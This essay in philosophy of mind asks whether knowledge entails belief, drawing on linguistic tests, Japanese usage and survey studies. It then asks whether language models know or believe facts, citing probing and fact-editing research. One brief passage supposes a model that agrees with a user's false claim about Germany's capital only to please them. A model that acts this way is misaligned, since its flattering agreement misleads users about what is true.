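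Perhaps people ask "How do you know?" because knowing is a success. "How did she prove that he was innocent?" is about a lawyer's method, while "Why did she prove it?" is about her motive. If knowledge is belief that has succeeded in some way, it would be natural to ask how it succeeded, and the traditional definition could then explain why people use "how".

There is still a good reply to the claim that knowing is a kind of believing. When we describe a belief more specifically, a "why" question is normally still a request for evidence, as in "Why do you firmly believe that?", "Why do you suspect that?" and "Why are you convinced of that?" If knowing were a kind of believing, we would expect "Why do you know that?" to be a request for evidence too. Instead, it is like "Why do you remember that the door was red?", which is about what made the colour memorable.

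A traditionalist can say that we already use "How do you know?" to ask for the evidence, so we can use "why" to ask about something else. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why we should use a different question word to ask for the evidence. This difficulty is more serious than any the adverbs raise.

The word "how" may matter less than Hacker thinks. He connects it with the means by which people attain knowledge, but Germans ask "Woher weißt du das?", literally "From where do you know that?", which concerns a source rather than a method. Many of the answers Austin imagined, such as "The keeper reported it", also name a source.

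### Why "believe" does not take questions

Linguists explain the embedded-question test in several ways. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, finds it striking that in many languages the verb for believing cannot take an embedded question, and contrasts this with the usual idea that knowledge is a strengthened form of belief.

One explanation is that "believe" can combine only with a clause that expresses a single proposition, such as "that the shop is shut". On a common analysis, "whether the shop is shut" stands for a set of possible answers, and "when the shop closes" stands for a larger set. The restriction would therefore make "Maria believes when the shop closes" ungrammatical. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain why "believe" has the restriction.

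Another explanation relies on factivity, the requirement that what is known be true. In the standard analysis, which Wurm sets out before revising it, belief is part of the meaning of "know", and to know when the shop closes is to know whichever answer is true. If so, the fact that "know" can be followed by a question does not by itself show that knowledge is something other than belief. Factivity also makes it natural for "know" to pick out the true answer to a question, and there is no reason to expect the same of "believe", which does not require truth.

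But the factive verbs are not exactly the verbs that can take a question. "Predict" can take "who will win" although it is not factive, and "regret" cannot take "whether she sold the house" although it is. Also, nothing obvious prevents "Maria believes when the shop closes" from meaning that she believes the true answer.

A more promising explanation starts from negation. "I don't believe John is nice" usually means that I believe he isn't nice. Linguists call "believe" a neg-raising verb because the "not" is attached to "believe" but seems to apply to "John is nice". "Predict" is not neg-raising, since someone who doesn't predict rain need not be predicting dry weather. According to *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025), several linguists have concluded that neg-raising verbs do not take questions. This fits "know", which takes questions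 and is not neg-raising. It also fits "be certain", which was a problem for the idea that only expressions for knowledge take questions. "Be certain" is not neg-raising either, since a person who isn't certain that Ann won need not be certain that she lost.

One theory of neg-raising, which *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences* (2019) describes, suggests why the two facts go together. On this theory, people who use "believe" ordinarily assume that the person in question has an opinion. With B for "Ann believes that" and p for "the shop is shut", the reasoning is:

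- Assumption: B(p) or B(not-p)
- Statement: not B(p)
- Conclusion: B(not-p)

Suppose "Ann believes whether the shop is shut" meant that she believes either that it is shut or that it isn't. People already assume this when they use the verb "believe", so the sentence could never tell anyone anything new. Semanticists have proposed that speakers hear sentences that are trivial in this way as ungrammatical. Questions with "who" or "when" have more than two possible answers and need a more elaborate version of the argument.

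The rule has apparent exceptions, such as "You won't believe who won". There "who won" works more like an exclamation, and "You won't believe whether she won" is still bad English. The 2025 paper on clausal embedding reports 497,684 uses of "believe" in a large body of text. Its parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, labelled 19,787 of them, about 4 per cent, as containing an embedded question. The parser sometimes mislabels other clauses as questions, so the true number is unclear.

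Supporters of the kind claim could ask why people assume an opinion when they use "believe" but not when they use "know". Perhaps believing involves taking a side and knowing does not. If so, the grammatical explanation would depend on a real difference between the two states. However, being certain also involves taking a side, and "be certain" is not neg-raising. "Want" is neg-raising, since "I don't want to go" usually means I want not to go, yet wanting is not a kind of belief. So the assumption seems to depend on the particular word.

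As Hacker noted, if we use the verb "believe" to report what Maria believes about when the shop closes, we have to supply a closing time. But we can also say "Maria has an opinion about when the shop closes", which reports a belief without giving its content. The restriction therefore applies to the verb and not to every way of reporting a belief.

### Evidence from Japanese

If the tests depended on accidents of English, we would not expect similar results in unrelated languages. Iida (2018), in *Knowledge and Belief Through the Mirror of Japanese*, finds that whether Japanese gives similar results depends on which words one examines. "Chishiki", the usual translation of the noun "knowledge", can describe something incorrect. "Shin-nen", the usual translation of "belief", suits convictions about how to live but not beliefs about the next train.

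The Japanese verbs are closer to the English ones. "Shiru", to know, is factive. A speaker who uses it to say she knows Taro went home has to take that back if she learns he is still around. The adverb for "mistakenly" also affects the two verbs differently. If someone mistakenly believed that Taro was coming, he wasn't coming. With "shiru", the same adverb implies that he really was coming and that the mistake was her getting the information. Factivity is enough to explain this, and the traditional definition of knowledge already includes it.

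Japanese provides some support for Hacker's view that people attain knowledge but not belief. Iida explains that "shiru" literally means getting to know, and that speakers use another form of it, "shitte-iru", for the resulting state. The verbs for believing fit this model less well, because one moment of thinking that Taro went home does not seem enough for a lasting belief.

It offers less support to Vendler, who thought that we know facts and believe propositions. Japanese speakers mark a clause with "koto" if it gives the object of a mental activity, and with "to" if it gives the content. When Hanako explains Taro's departure by saying that Jiro came, the "koto" clause says that Taro left and the "to" clause says that Jiro came. Iida argues that the object of knowledge is a fact, event or state and not a proposition, because a proposition exists whether or not it is true. He agrees with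 Vendler on this, but he suspects that knowledge also has a content, of the same sort as the content of a belief.

Japanese speakers can also use a "koto" clause with "shinjiru" (to believe), as in a sentence Iida translates as "Hanako believes the fact that Taro went home". McGinn's argument that knowledge and belief have different objects relied on such sentences being barely intelligible, so it seems to depend on how English speakers use "believe".

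Iida is cautious about drawing conclusions from grammar. He says a distinction might be an accident of one language, but if speakers of another can easily express it by paraphrase, that is some evidence that it is real. Factivity meets this standard, but McGinn's pair largely does not. The restriction on embedded questions appears in many languages, but that alone does not show whether it comes from the nature of belief or from a widespread habit of assuming that people have opinions.

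### How people use "know"

Philosophers usually make up their own examples, which may not be typical. In *A Corpus Study of “Know”*, Hansen, Porter and Francis (2019) instead took a random sample of 500 uses of "know" from a corpus of more than 520 million words of American speech and writing, and classified them by hand. About a third were conversational fillers such as "you know". Another 22.6 per cent reported knowledge of a fact, as in "I know that it's sunny", and 20.2 per cent had an embedded question, as in "I know who did it". A further 3.6 per cent had a phrase that amounts to a question, as when "know the governor of California" means know who the governor is.

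In this sample, people spoke of knowing the answer to a question about as often as they spoke of knowing that something is so. Epistemologists mostly write about knowing that something is so, so this finding supports Hacker's decision to start from questions. But how often people use a construction is weak evidence about what knowledge is, because the most common use in the sample was as a filler, and nobody would base a theory of knowledge on fillers.

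Hansen and colleagues also examined 100 sentences saying that someone "did not know that" or "does not know that" something was true. They found only one possible case in which the person had a true belief that fell short of knowledge. Usually the person had no idea. In one interview, for instance, a countess said she did not know that her blind date was the head of secret intelligence for Portugal and Spain.

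If she lacked the belief, she could have said that she did not believe it. Hansen and colleagues explain why people avoid saying this. "Believe" is neg-raising, so "I did not believe that he was the head of secret intelligence" would suggest that she thought he was not, and it would leave open whether he was. "I did not know" makes clear that he was, without suggesting that she had any opinion.

So people sometimes say "doesn't know" instead of "doesn't believe" to avoid a misunderstanding, even when the person lacks the belief. These denials fit the entailment claim that anyone who lacks a belief also lacks the corresponding knowledge. They fit the ability account equally well, because someone who has no idea who her date is can't say who he is or act on that fact.

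### Which test survives

The strongest reason for caution is that "argue" and "prove" differ in much the same ways as "believe" and "know", yet a proof is a kind of argument. We say that people argue passionately, but not that they passionately prove things. We ask how someone proved something, and if we ask why, we want to know her motive. We can say that a lawyer proved who committed a crime, but not that she "argued who committed it". Unless there is a relevant difference between the two pairs, the differences between "know" and "believe" on all three tests do not establish that knowledge is not a kind of belief.

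The comparison also weakens the argument that the ability account must be right because it explains all three results. The idea that "know" reports a success explains much of the same evidence, and a success need not be an ability. It may also consist partly in belief.

The adverb test is the weakest. Its general principle is false, and the adverbs that do separate the two verbs are compatible with accounts on which knowledge includes belief. The embedded-question test gives the most dependable result across languages, but it best supports a claim about the word "know", which is that people use it to identify those who have answers. The most likely reason "believe" does not take questions has little to do with the nature of belief.

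The how/why test holds up best against this reply, although linguists seem to have studied it less than embedded questions, and closer study might turn up a better explanation. It supports the claim that people get knowledge from a source or by some means, and that asking how they got it differs from asking for their reasons for a belief. It gives the kind claim modest support, because people use "why" to ask for evidence with "suspect" and "be convinced" but not with "know". Establishing the kind claim would also require showing that a belief cannot itself be something people attain. None of the three tests counts against the entailment claim, since knowledge could be something people attain and still always entail belief.

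## The view that models know without believing

A chatbot might know that the Great Fire of London was in 1666 without believing that or anything else. Anyone who holds this view has to reject the claim that knowledge entails belief, and the linguistic tests give no reason to reject it. A case of a person who knows something without believing it would be better evidence, since it would show that knowledge is possible without belief.

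### Kate's exam

The best-known candidate for knowledge without belief is Jean, the man in Colin Radford's history quiz who gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death while thinking that he is guessing. As Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) recount in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Jean is surprised by his success and concludes that he knows some English history after all. David Armstrong objected in 1969 that the case was too unclear to test a theory with. Radford replied that perhaps it was clear, and that philosophers might have missed this because they had learned the traditional definition of knowledge from too few examples.

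If Radford was right, people who have never studied philosophy should often say that someone knows something without believing it. To test this, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered candy bars to passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison for filling in a questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one question about it, using either "know" or "believe". Thirty people answered each version.

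One of the stories adapts Radford's quiz. Kate has studied hard for a history exam, and a few hours earlier she recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend. With a minute left she panics, cannot recall the date, decides she has to guess, and writes "1603".

The other four characters also have good information but do or say something that conflicts with it. Ben has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it. Juliet, a professor, has seen good evidence that student athletes are as capable as her other students, and says that they are, but treats them as less intelligent. Jamie has just watched a film in which aliens hatch in taps, and shouts a warning when her friend turns on a tap. Tim has ample evidence that his wife is having an affair but insists that she isn't.

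| Character | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
|---|---|---|
| Kate, the examinee | 87% | 37% |
| Ben, the driver | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, the professor | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie, the film-watcher | 83% | 30% |
| Tim, the husband | 87% | 67% |

The differences for Ben and Tim were small enough to be due to chance, but the other three were not.

Two results suggest that people don't avoid "believes" just because they could say "knows" and the weaker word would imply doubt. In one version of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's story, Kate writes "1613", which is the wrong year, so she can't know that Elizabeth died in 1613. Only 27 per cent said that she believed it, even though "knows" wasn't an option. And when a story described a man watching a tree fall in his garden, nearly everyone was willing to say that he believed it had fallen, even though they could have said that he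 knew.

These results do not show that most people reject the entailment claim. When the researchers asked 40 people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, 21 said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel conclude only that Radford's opinion is not unusual, so philosophers who disagree with it need to argue against it. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013), which reports four further studies, also concludes that the entailment claim should not be the default view.

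To explain their results, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel borrow an idea from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle called "know" a capacity verb, used of people who can get things right, and "believe" a tendency verb. People can have a capacity without much tendency to exercise it successfully. A juggler may be able to juggle six balls although most of her attempts fail. Similarly, Ben can recall that the bridge is closed, even if he tends to forget. On this account, someone who knows a fact has the information available to guide action, and someone who believes it also uses it with some consistency. The five characters would then be clear cases of knowledge and borderline cases of belief.

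### A weaker sense of "believe"

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought someone consciously endorses, from dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind. Knowledge cannot require occurrent belief, because people know that seven and five make twelve while they are asleep. The date is still in Kate's memory, and presumably guides her answer when she "guesses". Her panic only hides her belief, just as careful packaging stops a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile.

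Rose and Schaffer first repeated the experiment with a stricter design, asking each person both questions. Of the 35 people who answered, 18 said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it, which strengthened the result they were trying to overturn. They then asked a new group whether Kate "still believed", explaining that this meant still holding the information in her mind even if she could not access it. This time, 61 per cent said that she both knew and believed.

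That wording nearly supplies the answer. If believing the date only means having it in memory, anyone who thinks that Kate knew it because it was in her memory can hardly deny that she believed it. Rose and Schaffer take this worry seriously, and their next version avoids it. They added Dave, who studied as much as Kate but is asleep during the exam, and asked about him first. Since a sleeping person is not consciously endorsing anything, the question about Dave should lead people to think of belief as something that lasts through sleep. It seems to have worked, since 83 per cent said that Dave believed Elizabeth died in 1603. Forty-seven per cent then said that Kate both knew and believed it, and only 10 of the 53 said that she knew it without believing it.

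Jamie's story gave similar results. Rose and Schaffer suspected that disapproval of Juliet's prejudice was affecting the answers about her, so they compared her with a professor who thinks, on reflection, that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. The share who attributed knowledge fell from 32 out of 42 for Juliet to 22 out of 43 for him, and no combination of answers to the two questions had a majority.

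So Kate is a poor counterexample to the entailment claim if "believe" has its weaker sense. Wesley Buckwalter, David Rose and John Turri later made a similar distinction between thin belief, which is little more than storing information as true, and thick belief, which also involves something like endorsement. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* uses the stronger sense and proposes that belief requires mental assent but knowledge does not.

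If believing something only means storing it in a usable form, then anything that knows a fact also believes it, including a model that knows when the Great Fire happened. The view that models know without believing must therefore be about belief in a stronger sense, such as assent or consistent reliance.

The human cases are also limited because the people in them have many other beliefs. Kate may not fully believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, but she believes that she is sitting an exam and that the teacher has just spoken. Even if such a person can know something she doesn't believe, it doesn't follow that something with no beliefs could know anything.

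### Whether knowledge is the simpler idea

Psychologists have found a different reason to separate knowledge from belief. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge before belief*, argue that we don't have to work out what people believe before deciding what they know, as we would if we thought of knowledge as a belief that meets further conditions. From research on nonhuman primates, children and adults, they conclude that the ability to represent what others know is more basic than the ability to represent what they believe. Apes and monkeys seem to keep track of what others know without keeping track of their beliefs, children understand knowledge earlier than belief, and adults attribute knowledge more quickly. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, finds this convincing but points out that Phillips and colleagues don't explain what gives knowledge its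 advantage.

Antilici notes in *Knowledge First* that Williamson had already raised a point about children's development in a footnote. If the concept of belief were part of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first, but they seem not to.

But the order in which people learn two concepts does not show how the things are related. Children learn to recognise dogs long before they have the concept of a mammal, yet every dog is a mammal. Similarly, a child could recognise knowledge before having any concept of belief, even if everyone who knows something also believes it.

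The research bears more directly on how people talk about chatbots. A user who says that a chatbot knows the rules of chess may not have considered whether it believes anything. If she hasn't, her remark is only weak evidence that the chatbot has beliefs. It is also weak evidence that the chatbot has knowledge, because a quick, automatic judgement that works well for people and other animals could be wrong about a machine that resembles them only in how it answers.

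### Reliable answers

The ability account, which would explain all three linguistic tests, gives a better reason to say that models know things. It treats answering questions as central to knowing, so a model that can reliably say when the Great Fire happened has at least a large part of what it takes to know the date. The practical uses of "know" that Hacker describes also fit models, since many people now ask a chatbot when they want to find something out.

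The distinction between capacity and tendency may fit a model even better than it fits Kate. Suppose a model gives the boiling point of ethanol correctly when asked directly, but gets it wrong in the middle of a long story about a distillery. The model evidently has the information but does not use it consistently. On Ryle's account, we could say that it knows the boiling point without quite believing it. Researchers would have to measure how consistent models are.

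However, a model's right answer could be lucky, like Larry's about California's capital. The model might produce "1666" only because that number often appears near the word "London". Such a model would probably fail if the question changed a little. To distinguish it from a model that has the ability, one has to ask about the fact in many ways or examine the model's internal workings.

Researchers often don't define what it would mean for a model to know something. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) observe that claims about what models know are common in the technical literature, and find gaps and inconsistencies in what researchers mean by them. However, at least two proposals define what a model's knowledge would be.

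### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition of tacit knowledge, which falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because its programmers have written statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" into a store that it searches. A system conforms to a rule if its answers match those the rule would give. For example, a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs correctly may give answers that fit both a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils, and the answers alone do not show which rule, if either, explains them. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody has written the rule into it but something inside it does what the rule describes.

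Davies set three conditions for this. Budding illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs have meanings. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower plainly do.
- Causal systematicity: inputs that concern the same fact lead to their outputs through a common cause. One mechanism should be at work in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and in "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail this condition.
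- Syntactic structure: the inputs that concern the same fact share some property that makes the network send them through that common mechanism.

Davies himself thought neural networks fail the last condition. Their pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern marks every input about coffee. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with related meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough for the network to treat related inputs alike.

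Researchers can test whether a model's answers have common causes by altering the model. If a single mechanism produces every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, changing that mechanism should change all of those answers and no others. If the model has memorised separate sentences, changing one should affect only that one.

Budding relies on an experiment of this sort by Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought back the right answer. This led them to certain middle layers, where they altered weights to make the model give a different answer, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome rather than Paris. The model usually also gave the new answer to reworded prompts, and most unrelated answers stayed the same. After an edit that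 placed the tower in Berlin, a model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

That is good evidence against sentence-by-sentence memorisation, at least for GPT-J, the early model Budding discusses. It is weaker evidence about where the model stores facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, so a fact may not be stored in the parts identified by the tracing method, and a common cause may be spread over several layers. Budding calls the evidence preliminary for these reasons and because the edits sometimes failed to carry over or changed unrelated answers.

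She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. People can generally use a belief for many purposes, whereas they may use tacit knowledge of grammar only to form and understand sentences. If a model could use its stored facts only for similarly narrow purposes, that would be a reason to say that it knows without believing. But the remark about the Brandenburg Gate suggests that models can use a fact about the Eiffel Tower for more than naming its city.

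Treating this structure as knowledge raises a further problem. Before the edit, the model stores the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and afterwards that it is in Rome. The same kind of mechanism produces its answers in both cases, so both meet Davies's conditions equally well. Yet the edited model does not know that the tower is in Rome, because that is false. The structure Budding describes could therefore be common to knowledge and false belief. An account of knowledge would also have to require that the stored information is true and that the model acquired it reliably, which begins to look like the traditional definition.

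The other proposal avoids claiming that models know things as people do. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul (2024), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish instrumental from worldly knowledge. A model gains instrumental knowledge by using next-word generation as an instrument. Worldly knowledge is the ordinary human kind, which they connect with structured mental models of how the world works. They allow that a language model could recover some worldly knowledge to the extent that it acquires such world models. The proposal therefore allows for degrees between a human being and a device that only handles words, though calling the lower end "knowledge" assumes that skill at a task with words can be a way of knowing.

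### The encyclopaedia

An encyclopaedia also gives right answers. Looking up the year of the Great Fire of London in one is more dependable than asking a friend, but nobody concludes that the book knows when the fire was. If a model differs from the book only in being easier to consult, the model doesn't know either.

A defender of the ability account can reply that the book has no ability to answer questions, since the reader has to find the entry and understand it. Even when people depend heavily on written records, we credit the knowledge to the people. *Belief May Not Be a Necessary Condition for Knowledge* (2014) questions whether knowledge requires belief, using the kind of case found in arguments that a mind can extend beyond the head. In a standard example, a man with a failing memory writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. Perhaps he knows where the museum is before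 he looks it up, but the notebook certainly doesn't. A sceptic could likewise say that a model adds to what its users know without knowing anything itself.

Causal systematicity also distinguishes the model from the printed book. If a printer changes "Paris" to "Rome" in the entry on the Eiffel Tower, the entry on Paris will still list the tower among its sights. But the same objection can be made with a database instead of a book. A railway's enquiry system might use a single record to answer every question about a given train, so that changing the record would change every answer. Budding counts statements in a database like this as explicit knowledge, which is more than she claims for language models. But if a printed timetable doesn't literally know when the trains leave, it is hard to see why storing the same times electronically should make a difference.

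### Being guided by a fact

John Hyman's version of the ability account requires the ability to be guided by the facts, which takes more than giving right answers. A printed timetable isn't guided by anything. The enquiry system might stop selling tickets for a cancelled train, but it can make almost no other use of the cancellation.

Suppose a user tells a language model that she has a meeting in York at three and that the 12.30 train is cancelled, then asks it to plan her day. It might suggest an earlier train, move her lunch and draft a message warning a colleague that she could be late. The cancellation affects each part of the plan in a different and sensible way. If a human assistant had produced the plan, we would say without hesitation that the fact had guided the assistant.

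Developers also connect models to tools, software that lets them search the web, run programs or make bookings. With these, the model could look up the timetable, see that the train is cancelled and book another one. This strengthens the comparison with a human assistant because the cancellation now affects what the model does as well as what it writes. Tools also give the model a way to correct itself, since an error message from a failed booking may lead it to check the timetable again, whereas a wrong date in an encyclopaedia stays wrong until someone corrects it.

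Acting on information is not enough for knowledge. A car's navigation system reroutes the driver around a closed road, but few people would insist that it literally knows the road is closed. It can use that fact in only a few ways, and cannot use it to explain why a parcel is late or to advise a neighbour to cycle. A language model can use the same fact in all these ways, so Hyman's condition does separate the model from the book and the database, although only by degree.

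A fact can guide someone who is acting on another person's aim. A taxi driver adopts his passenger's aim for the journey, and facts about the traffic guide him. So someone who argues that facts guide only those who treat them as reasons, and that a model has no aims of its own for a fact to bear on, would also have to show that a model cannot adopt an aim. That is a much stronger claim, and models' behaviour with tools makes it less plausible.

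The greater difficulty is that a model that meets Hyman's condition also seems to have beliefs. On his definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel like someone who knows it, and a model that dependably plans around the cancelled train is disposed to act that way. The model may feel nothing, but a traveller who is too calm to mind the cancellation still believes the train is cancelled.

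Mistakes make it harder to avoid attributing belief to models. Suppose the website is out of date and the 12.30 is running after all. The model books a later train, just as it would if the 12.30 had been cancelled. It didn't know that the 12.30 was cancelled, because the train was running. If a human assistant had done this, we would say she booked the later train because she believed the 12.30 was cancelled. Someone who says that models know but never believe needs another explanation. Wrong information alone doesn't explain the booking, because a website can contain the same information without booking a train. Whatever state explains why the model acted on the information would play much of the role that belief plays in people. The view is therefore easier to defend when a model can use a fact but often fails to, as Ben does with the bridge, than when it uses the fact reliably.

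## The view that models have beliefs, some of which are knowledge

On this view, a belief is knowledge if it is true and has a good enough basis. If the out-of-date website had been right, the model that booked a later train would have had the same belief, that the 12.30 was cancelled, but it might have known it.

The view easily accounts for facts that change. Suppose Germany moved its capital to Hamburg tomorrow. A model trained last year would have the same weights and, without a web search, would still answer "Berlin". It may know today that Berlin is the capital, but tomorrow it would merely believe it. Cook Wilson would reply that a state that can continue after the fact has changed was never knowledge. But people who missed the news would still answer "Berlin" too, so his reply implies that hardly anyone knows what the capital of Germany is.

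All this assumes that models have beliefs. Philosophers have argued that they do, based on models' internal workings and their behavior.

### What a model represents

If representationalists are right about belief, a model must be able to represent things before it can believe anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions that rival theories set for representing the world. A model's inner states should carry information about the world and affect what the model does. Some theories also require that the model reason with these states in familiar ways, that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, or that a process like natural selection has shaped them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet all five conditions.

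Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or described the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a program that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

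The probe might have learned the game itself and worked out the board from a record of the moves. To check, the researchers altered the activity so that a square would read as a different colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. They had also left a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it did equally well on those. Both results suggest that the model was keeping track of a board, though other researchers argue that it does so partly through a patchwork of narrow rules. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found similar evidence in Llama-2, which had learned only from ordinary text. They could read the rough locations of cities and landmarks from its activity.

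Representing something is not the same as believing it. A model or a human speechwriter may well represent the earth as flat while writing a speech for a flat-earther. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that belief also requires robust dispositions to act. They conclude that models represent the world but leave open whether the models have beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, so whatever they store may be too rigid to count as beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn within a conversation. If a user shows it a reliable report that the capital has moved to Hamburg, its later answers can reflect the move. Under Helton's condition, the model could then have beliefs in the conversation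 but perhaps none in its weights. It would have active beliefs without lasting ones behind them, the reverse of Kate's position in her history exam as Rose and Schaffer described it.

### Learning about the world from text

Some sceptics deny that a model trained only on text can represent the world at all. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined in 2020 a highly intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the islanders. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not connect the word with the thing, because it has never seen anything on land.

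Goldstein and Levinstein first answer that the connection can be indirect. Cats do not affect a text-only model directly, as they affect our eyes, but they cause people to write about them, and this writing shapes the model. Some representations need no such causal chain. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm, though neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both.

A causal connection to the world removes an obstacle to saying that models have beliefs, but it does not show that they do. An encyclopaedia's entry on cats is also causally connected to cats, and the entry has no beliefs. A stronger argument is that a capable enough reader can form hypotheses about what produced a text, much as scientists infer microscopic causes from visible effects. Adam Shai and colleagues found something like this in 2024 when they trained networks on sequences generated by a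 process with hidden states. The networks' internal activity came to reflect how likely each hidden state was, given the sequence so far.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus. They would want to know whether it has an internal model of the catapult that guides its predictions. They also point out that many current systems take in images and that some control robotic limbs, though this doesn't apply to a model that has received only text.

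The objection is probably strongest for words such as "red" or "heavy", which people learn largely through their senses. It is weaker for claims about capital cities, because laws and institutions make a city a capital, and most people who know that Berlin is the capital of Germany learned it from words alone.

### Behaviour that belief predicts

Interpretationists think that belief does not depend on any particular kind of inner state, a view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 formulation, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational.

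Models that write software fit this description well. When asked to repair a program, such a model may divide the job into parts, edit several files, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. We can explain why it edits one file and not another by saying it believes the fault is in the first.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, find further support for this view in models' use of new names. If a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, it is hard to explain how it could coin a name and use it to refer to something. An interpretationist has the simple explanation that the model has beliefs and intentions, as a person who coins a name does.

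Interpretationism implies that a car's navigation system also believes that a road is closed, since we can predict its route by supposing that it does. This may seem absurd, but interpretationists can accept it. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on their view very simple creatures can have beliefs, and that having them does not require consciousness or intelligence. But such weak requirements make it less informative to say that a model has beliefs.

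A more serious problem is that beliefs explain behaviour only together with desires. Suppose a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin, the user insists it is Hamburg, and the model apologises and agrees. The model may have changed its mind, or it may still believe the capital is Berlin and want to please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the second possibility when they discuss why models' answers vary so much.

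The model's later behaviour might settle the matter. If the user then asks for a flight to the German capital and the model books one to Berlin, it probably never changed its mind. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that, in simple decision problems, the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict their choices, especially for more capable models. But conversations often don't include a choice that would reveal what the model believes.

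### Finding a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can show what a model believes. Economists can measure people's confidence by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions for such a tag to count as a representation of belief, each of which is a matter of degree.

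**Accuracy.** The tag should usually be right about things on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. A pattern of activity that depended on sentence length, for example, would fail because it would be almost the same for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain".

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, for a reason that resembles one of Davidson's. Someone interpreting a stranger's language has to start with obvious matters, on which the stranger is probably right, and can look for mistakes only later. True beliefs would also help explain why models perform so well. This starting point fits Williamson's idea, that mere belief is botched knowing, at least as well as it fits the view that belief comes first.

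**Coherence** requires the tag to give the same result for sentences with the same meaning, and opposite results for a sentence and its negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, but their test sentences included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

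Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires that the same method of reading a model's internal tag for truth work for every subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A method that worked for "Berlin is in Germany" might therefore fail for "Berlin is not in France". Herrmann and Levinstein call the condition pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently in different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to read them.

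The **use** condition requires the model to rely on the tag when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day, then changing its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the tag. If it still recommends the umbrella, the tag fails this condition, however accurate it is.

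A tag could meet one condition and still represent something other than the model's beliefs. For example, a tag for what most Westerners believe would be accurate about well-known facts, but it would represent other people's beliefs rather than the model's own. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has a tag that meets all four conditions.

### Five definitions of knowledge and one capital city

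Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to models and suggest how to test for each. By their definition of belief, a model believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany if it has high confidence in that statement compared with the alternatives, such as that the capital is Hamburg. Herrmann and Levinstein require much more for belief.

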